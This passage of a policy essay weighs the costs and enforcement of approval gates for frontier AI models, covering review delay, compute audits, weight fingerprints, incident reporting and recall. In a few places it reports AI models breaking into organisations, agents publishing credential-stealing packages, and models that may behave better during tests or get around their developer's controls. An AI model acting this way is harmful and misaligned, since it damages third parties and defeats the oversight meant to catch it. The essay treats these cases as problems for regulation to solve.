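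Regulators may also give too much weight to an imagined disaster, since almost any burden looks small beside the end of the world. Carpenter and Ezell warn that being able to imagine a terrible outcome does not justify the most restrictive rule. They want regulators to also consider how people would probably respond as the danger developed.

### The same gates at a lower price

In the example, delay accounts for 96 percent of the cost, so a regulator can cut the cost far more by shortening the delay than by asking for less evidence. Suppose a reviewer has three objections that take 10, 20 and 30 days to answer. If the reviewer raises each one only after closing the previous one, the applicant waits 60 days. If the reviewer raises all three on the first day and different teams work on them, the applicant waits 30. At $20 million a day, that saves $600 million without lowering the standard.

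Work on separate objections can't always run in parallel. If Larkfield had retrained Heron to answer one objection, it would have had to repeat many of the tests that answered the others. The reviewer should therefore first settle anything that might change the model, then run the remaining work in parallel. This requires a complete list of objections early. Late objections cause delays mainly because they force work to be done in sequence.

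Adding gates increases the share of sound projects that are wrongly held at least once. If each gate wrongly holds 5 percent of sound projects and the mistakes are independent, about 14 percent are held at least once with three gates (1 − 0.95³) and about 23 percent with five (1 − 0.95⁵). In practice the mistakes would probably overlap, because an unusual but sound model might worry every reviewer. Fewer sound projects would then be held, but some would be held repeatedly.

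If a wrongful hold lasts 30 days, each gate delays a sound project by an average of 1.5 days, which costs $30 million. A gate could recover that cost by cutting the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by 0.003 percentage points. Wrongful holds are therefore a poor reason to abolish a useful gate, but a good reason to remove one that duplicates another and so catches almost nothing new.

Clear requirements also save time. In a 2017 study of high-risk medical devices, Ariel Dora Stern found that the first product of a new type spent 34 percent longer in FDA review than later ones, or about seven months. Technical novelty explained little of this difference, but reviews became much shorter once the FDA had published objective guidelines. Nearly every early frontier model submitted for approval would be the first of its type, so writing the requirements before opening the gate could save more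 time than hiring extra reviewers.

Some evidence takes almost no extra work to gather because developers already collect it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Perplexity is precise and easy to collect, but Larsen and colleagues show how a company could game it. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, so it looks incapable, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would have to inspect the training data and methods for subtler tricks, which would add back some of the work.

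### How much evidence is enough

Economists treat approval as a problem of when to stop testing. Suppose releasing a safe model brings a benefit *B*, releasing a dangerous one causes harm *H*, and the regulator believes the model is safe with probability *q*. Release is better than refusal when

*q* × *B* > (1 − *q*) × *H*, which means *q* > *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

If the benefit is $10 billion and the harm is $1 trillion, the regulator should be at least 99 percent sure the model is safe before approving it. A developer that owns $100 billion can't lose more than that, so it would release the model at 91 percent. This lower standard is the economic argument for giving someone else the decision, because a voluntary gate leaves it with the developer, which would bear only a small part of the harm.

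Testing takes money and time, so neither side should test forever. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out a general rule for when to stop. A decision-maker should approve once confidence rises above one level, reject once it falls below a lower one, and keep testing in between. The more money and time each test takes, the closer together the two levels should be.

In a 2007 model, Daniel Carpenter and Michael Ting added a firm with its own interests. The firm knows more than the regulator about its product's quality, though not everything, and both can see its test results. After each round of testing, the firm can test again, apply for approval or give up. The regulator's higher standard makes the firm test more, but testing also reduces the number of applicants. A firm with a good product but little money may have to quit before it can convince the regulator, while a rich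 one can afford to keep testing.

In a 2019 paper, Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani studied who should decide whether a product goes to market. In their model, a firm pays for research to persuade a regulator and has no reason to continue once the regulator is persuaded. A higher standard therefore produces more research, unless it is so high that the firm abandons the product. They found that society does better by leaving the decision to the firm when evidence is expensive enough.

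That result is the best theoretical argument against gates for frontier models, because delay makes evidence very expensive. But the argument depends on the size of the harm. Giving the firm freedom saves research costs but leads to more bad releases, and a possible trillion-dollar loss can outweigh a billion-dollar saving. The theoretical models also depend on tests being informative. If a dangerous model can pass as easily as a safe one, more testing adds cost without changing *q*, and the regulator has to decide based on its initial belief.

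A regulator that can withdraw a product as soon as trouble appears can approve it on weaker evidence and learn from real use. By the same reasoning, a developer should have more evidence before releasing open weights, because it can't recall them.

### Who can afford the gate

The tests a gate requires cost about the same whoever runs them, so the gate favors large companies even if its reviewers treat everyone equally. Evidence that costs $50 million would take less than seven hours of Anthropic's revenue, but a full year of revenue for a start-up with $50 million in annual sales.

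In 1990 Lacy Glenn Thomas found that FDA regulation had devastated research productivity at smaller American drug companies. Larger companies also lost some productivity, but the sales they gained from reduced competition outweighed the loss. Stern similarly found that small firms were less likely to be first to market with a new type of medical device. A company can therefore support a rule that raises its own costs and still benefit overall.

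Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. Anthropic's motives matter less than which companies the law covers. A company that can pay $1 billion for a training run can probably pay $50 million to show that the result is safe, and a high compute threshold would exempt companies that use less compute. It is harder to decide what to require of a small laboratory that finds a much cheaper way to train a frontier model. Its model could be just as dangerous, so exempting it would defeat the purpose of the gates, but the full cost of passing them could keep the laboratory from ever competing.

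A regulator can reduce the disadvantage to small developers without lowering the standard. The FDA waives the fee for a small company's first drug application. Waiving the fee for AI would barely help, because the tests cost ten times as much. Shared testing facilities or public grants for outside testing would help more, and a levy on large developers could fund them.

Better design won't remove the tension between oversight and competition. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may work best in an industry with few firms, because the regulator can watch them all. A gate that discourages newcomers would make the regulator's job easier, but it would also reduce competition and give the remaining companies more power.

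### Delay and the lead over China

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how much Chinese laboratories learn from American models. They train on the models' answers, a method called distillation, and adopt techniques that American companies paid to discover. The article argues that the usual objection to slowing American developers, that Chinese ones would keep going and overtake them, fails to account for this.

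Chinese models trail American ones by an estimated six to seven months, and would trail by 13 to 14 if they couldn't follow them. The longer figure comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which calculated that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That alone should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese laboratories make up roughly half of it through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones.

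The effect of a gate then depends on which stage it delays. If American companies keep developing models but release each one six months later, Chinese laboratories also have to wait six months longer to copy it. The underlying American lead might stay the same or even grow. At first, though, Chinese companies could still learn from the models already on sale and close the gap in available products.

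A gate before training slows American progress itself, but capability grows slowly with computing power. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead, each halving of American computing power would shorten that lead by a little over three months. ChinaTalk concludes that limits of this kind would shorten the lead but probably not eliminate it.

This argument is persuasive about release but weaker about earlier stages. It relies on rough estimates of how much Chinese developers copy, and that amount may be changing. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defenses have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defenses hold, delaying a release would no longer slow Chinese laboratories much, but they would also have lost their main shortcut. Whether or not the defenses hold, a valuable model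 could still be stolen while it waits for approval.

Even a 13-month lead may be too short for some purposes. Lifland believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, which the United States could not manage alone. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement with China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. A review of 30 or 60 days fits within either estimate of the lead, but a delay of several years would fit only if China agreed to slow down too.

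## Enforcement, later changes and reopened objections

A gate is worth having only if developers obey it. A regulator that refuses permission must be able to detect and prove that a developer has gone ahead anyway, and impose a penalty that outweighs the developer's gain. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Verifying compliance is easier than proving a model safe, because an inspector can establish how many chips a company used, and which model its staff were running on a given day, without knowing what the model might do next.

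### Finding a large training run

A regulator needs notice before training starts. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) suggests that developers report the planned dates, compute and data, the model's expected abilities, the location and owner of the data center, and who will test the model. Companies already have this information. The regulator can also check the entries against one another, because a run of a given size needs a certain number of chips for a certain time.

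Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer of Heron, declares a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run should take

3 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days

If the data center's records show that those chips ran at that rate for 130 days, the chips performed about 4.5 × 10²⁶ operations, and Larkfield would have to explain the extra half.

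Under Belfield's plan for domestic regulation, auditors would receive detailed, anonymized reports of how the largest data centers use their chips. They could also send a cryptographic challenge to random chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an undeclared run. The challenge would not reveal the content of the work to the auditor. Inspectors could visit to check that nobody had tampered with the chips.

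These checks suit a single very large pretraining run but are weaker for reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time writing answers, as it does when serving customers. A regulator can't tell the two apart by counting busy chips, so it would also need records of what each group of chips was doing.

### The powers that exist in 2026

| Tool | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
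| Notice of large training runs | Within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that a model will | None since President Trump revoked the 2023 order |
| Usage records from data centers | No routine duty | No routine duty |
| Inspection | The Commission can demand documents and test models; it can visit premises in cases about certain AI systems | No power written for frontier models |
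| Whistleblowers | An anonymous reporting tool | California protects staff who work on the gravest risks; no federal law specific to AI |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million in New York from January 2027 |

The European notice must include the developer's compute estimate and the method used to make it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission's AI Office first used its new powers in late August, when it sent information requests to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. One set covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s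 First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

The AI Office is small for this job, with 40 of its 140 staff working on safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It also faces political pressure. When Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Researchers and civil society groups still urged the Commission to use its powers. One of them, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, according to Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

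In the United States, the White House Accord carries no penalties and names no agency to supervise it, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might fill this gap by punishing companies that break public promises. That could work for a promise to hire an auditor by 31 December, but a promise of "robust" controls would be much harder to enforce.

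*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends California's law as a first step that relies on companies to design their own precautions and lets officials check their claims. The law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. At the federal level, protection for AI whistleblowers and mandatory incident reports may win large majorities in the new Congress, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, but neither has passed.

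### A penalty large enough to matter

A fine deters a company when its amount multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a company releases a model 60 days before it has permission and earns an extra $20 million a day, or $1.2 billion in all. If its annual revenue is $68 billion, which was Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026, the largest European fine would be about $2 billion. That fine would deter the company only if the chance of paying it in full were at least 59 percent. California's maximum fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of the company's revenue.

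An order to stop using a system can hurt more than a fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects the EU to issue more corrective orders than large fines in its first year of enforcement, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks customers should worry most about having to stop using a system until someone proves that it complies. A regulator with an approval gate can also threaten to refuse to consider a company's next model. That threat eventually led to the breakthrough in the Volkswagen case.

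### How Volkswagen's tests came apart

Volkswagen's software turned up a diesel car's emission controls only during laboratory tests. American law forbids such software, so a car that had it could pass the test and still be illegal.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure car emissions on ordinary roads. In results published in May 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

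California's Air Resources Board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency asked Volkswagen to explain. The company blamed technical faults and in December 2014 recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. California then tested updated cars and found they still emitted too much. The two agencies said they would not certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the difference. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told a California official about the software, and the company formally admitted it two weeks later.

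The official test never caught the software in the roughly six years the cars had been on sale. Outsiders found the discrepancy by measuring the cars in ordinary use. If California had closed its objection when Volkswagen announced the recall, the cheating could have continued, so a regulator should repeat a test after a claimed fix. The penalties were also far larger than those in American AI law. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, and two of its employees went to prison.

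The comparison with AI is imperfect because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, while a model may behave better during a test without anyone at the company intending it. A rule for AI should therefore apply to the difference in behavior itself, with the heaviest penalties for a company that caused it or hid it.

### Checking what runs inside the company

People outside the company can observe an unapproved release, since customers use the model, rivals study it, and a regulator can buy an account. But unapproved internal use may leave evidence only in the company's records and its staff's memories.

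Outsiders learned of some internal models in 2026 because the models attacked other organizations. An OpenAI model that the company didn't plan to release did most of the damage in the Hugging Face break-in. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into real organizations during security tests because a faulty setup left the test environment connected to the internet. If a model quietly helped to build its successor, there would be no outside victim to report it.

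The law is also weakest for models used only inside the company. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that the act clearly applies to models on the EU market, but it is uncertain whether it covers purely internal ones. California requires developers to submit summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But developers choose which assessments to carry out, so, as LawAI observes, they can limit what the state learns by assessing the risk less thoroughly.

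A regulator could do better by requiring a list of approved internal projects and access logs that staff can't alter. It could also check that the model on a company's servers is the one it approved. When the agency approves Heron, it can compute a digital fingerprint, a short code derived from the file of weights. Changing even one weight produces a different code. Inspectors can later compute the code for the file on any server and compare it with the original. The code reveals nothing useful about the weights, which meets a condition in the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that checks should not expose a developer's secrets.

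Inspectors could check a random sample of servers instead of every one. If 2 percent of servers ran a different model, checking 150 at random would find at least one of those with 95 percent probability. The sample has to come from a complete list of servers, which is another reason to require records from data centers.

The fingerprint covers only the weights, not the added software and computing power that Ball and Ramakrishnan also count as sources of risk. The agency therefore needs a dated record of Heron's standing instructions, misuse filters, tools and limits on reasoning time. It can also check the public version by buying access as an ordinary customer, repeating some of the approval tests and looking for differences too large to be due to chance.

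### Which changes need a new review

The FDA classifies manufacturing changes to an approved drug by their likely effect. A company needs approval before it sells a drug made with a major change. It must notify the agency of a moderate change and may have to wait 30 days before selling the drug. It lists minor changes in an annual report. It can usually strengthen a safety warning at once. For medical devices that use AI, the FDA can also approve a plan for future changes, including the tests each change must pass.

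A frontier regulator could sort changes by asking which closed objections depended on the thing that is about to change. For Heron, the answers might be:

| Change | Evidence it weakens | Suitable review |
|---|---|---|
| Months of further training | Most tests of abilities and safeguards | New tests and a decision before release |
| A tool that lets Heron run commands on customers' computers | Break-in tests done without the tool | The same tests with the tool connected, before launch |
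| Retraining by customers | The closure of the second issue paper, which relied on keeping this service off | The objection reopens automatically |
| Release to many more people | Assumptions about how many will try to misuse it | A decision based on expected misuse and monitoring |
| A stricter misuse filter | Very little | Immediate use, with notice to the agency |

Wider access can raise the danger even if the model stays the same. If 1 in 1,000 attempts to get help with a break-in succeeds, 2,000 attempts a month lead to two successes. If a wider release brings 200,000 attempts a month, 200 succeed.

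European law uses a simpler test. Any further training by the original developer counts as part of the same model's life, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), so the developer's duties continue, but the training doesn't by itself create a new model to notify. Another company takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and those duties cover only the modification, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. For a model of Heron's size, that company could use almost 10²⁶ operations before taking on those duties, about five times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The rule is easy to apply and spares thousands of small businesses, but it can miss dangerous changes that take little compute, such as retraining that removes a safeguard.

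Some changes affect a company's operations more than its products. ARI wants developers to file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated AI research and how well people still oversee it, and to report any material change within four business days. This would let a regulator reconsider a decision about internal use that had assumed close human supervision.

### When an incident reopens an objection

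An objection is closed on the evidence available at the time, and real use can later contradict that evidence. Suppose the board approved Heron on the basis that attackers get useful help in no more than 1 of 1,000 attempts. Larkfield's monitors later examine 1,000 attempts that use a new method and find five successes. If the rate were still 1 in 1,000, only about one in 270 such samples would contain five or more successes. The agency should reopen the objection, state what would close it again, and limit any hold to the uses the objection affects.

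This works only if the agency hears about the five successes. LawAI finds large gaps in Europe and California. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment, so a break-in that damages no physical object may not qualify. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but are not binding. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office but not a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords and other credentials.

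California's definition of a reportable incident has four categories, and three apply only after physical harm. The theft of a frontier model's weights, for example, is reportable only if it causes death or injury, when it is too late to protect the weights. The governor has ordered officials to recommend a better definition. LawAI's proposal would require a report whenever someone steals unreleased weights, a model gets around its developer's controls, or a model carries out a cyberattack by itself, whether or not anyone is hurt. It would also give the state power to compel records and testimony.

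Developers may hesitate to report an incident that could get their product shut down. LawAI suggests protecting those who report from sanctions, as aviation does. That would bring in more reports, including near misses, though a careless company could use a prompt report to escape punishment for ignoring a known fault. The protection could reasonably cover the report but not any earlier concealment. The regulator should also remain free to impose a hold, so that customers are protected even when the company avoids a fine.

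### Suspension, recall and open weights

Suspension stops the use of a model temporarily, while revocation ends its approval. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can comply within hours, as Anthropic did when it shut off Fable 5.

Aviation shows how a regulator can end a suspension without starting certification again. After the second 737 MAX crash in March 2019, the FAA grounded the aircraft. In November 2020 it published the changes required before each one could fly again, including new flight control software and pilot training. An AI regulator could name the faulty safeguard and the tests its replacement must pass. It could also require developers to keep an earlier approved model ready, so that hospitals and other customers would not lose service altogether.

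Recall fails once a model's weights are public, because anyone can copy the file. If 100,000 people had downloaded a model and a recall removed 99.9 percent of the copies, 100 would remain, and any one of them could be copied to replace those removed. The developer also can't update the model on other people's computers or see how those people use it.

In the earlier example of a possible $1 trillion harm, the regulator needed to be 99 percent sure that a model was safe. If the regulator could withdraw a hosted model in time to prevent nine-tenths of the harm, 91 percent would be enough. For open weights, the requirement stays at 99 percent.

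Approval at the gate before open release should not rely on protections that the developer cannot enforce afterwards, such as account bans and filters on its own servers. Specialist testers should examine the model in a secure facility, after retraining and with its refusals removed. The developer could first offer the model through its own service for several months to see how people misuse it while it can still be withdrawn.

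Open weights have benefits that a strict gate would prevent. Outside researchers can study the model, companies can keep their data on their own computers, and no government or developer can switch the model off. The last benefit will appeal to customers who lost Fable 5 overnight. Refusing a release also achieves little if an equally dangerous model is already public. Regulators should assess each danger separately when they compare a model with what is already public, since it might add nothing to existing hacking tools but a great deal to someone's knowledge of biology.

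### Models from abroad or below the threshold

A compute threshold misses some dangerous models and will miss more as algorithms improve. It isn't publicly known whether the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was trained with more than the 10²⁶ operations that trigger California's law. LawAI would apply incident-reporting duties to developers rather than to individual models, so the duties would cover all of a developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training. A regulator could also have the power to call in a particular model for review. Neither measure would help much with a small company that has never trained a large model, so a government would still need defenses that work no matter who built the attacker's tool.

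The larger objection is that a national gate only moves the risk. A developer may train its model in a country with weaker rules, or a foreign rival may release a similar model, and the harm can still cross the border. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* treats such relocation and cross-border harm as two of four reasons for states to cooperate.

A gate can reduce the total danger even if it pushes some development abroad, so the objection is weaker than it seems. Suppose models developed at home account for 80 percent of the danger and a gate halves the danger from them, removing 40 points. The gate would be useless only if it added at least 40 points abroad. Relocating is also difficult, because a frontier laboratory would have to move its staff, power supply and chips.

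Chips are the easiest of these to control. Belfield notes that many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each product controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield proposes a registry of chips, random audits, and an agreement under which only countries with certified safety rules could import the most advanced ones. The agreement would put pressure on countries that rely on imports, but less on China, which is building its own chip industry. Smuggling would weaken the agreement further. It would also give the few countries that supply the chips great power over all the others.

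A government can also enforce its rules by restricting access to its market. The EU AI Act covers models placed on the European market wherever their developers are based, so an American or Chinese company has to comply if it wants to sell there. The threat of exclusion has little effect on a developer that gives its weights away or works only for its own government.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would let a network of national AI safety institutes pause development above a compute threshold if they judged the risk unacceptable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors halting the race to superintelligence, writes in its *Summary* (2026) that inspectors verifying such an agreement would need to track the location of chips, confirm that the chips were not running large training jobs, and certify the results of model tests. Some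 of this needs little new technology, since inspectors could visit data centers and count chips, much as American and Russian inspectors counted nuclear weapons under the START treaties.

An essay in UN Today calls verification "close to impossible" because AI is so hard to define, measure and monitor. An article in War on the Rocks gives reasons to be more hopeful about verifying the largest projects. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is easier to recognize than a biological weapons program, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. That ambiguity is one reason the treaty against biological weapons still has no standing inspection system.

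Both views can be right about different things. Inspectors could probably find a huge data center and limit the size of its training runs. They would have much more trouble detecting a better algorithm, a small model retrained for hacking, or a copy of stolen weights. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore make an approval gate before large training runs workable in both countries, but each would have to deal with smaller models by other means.
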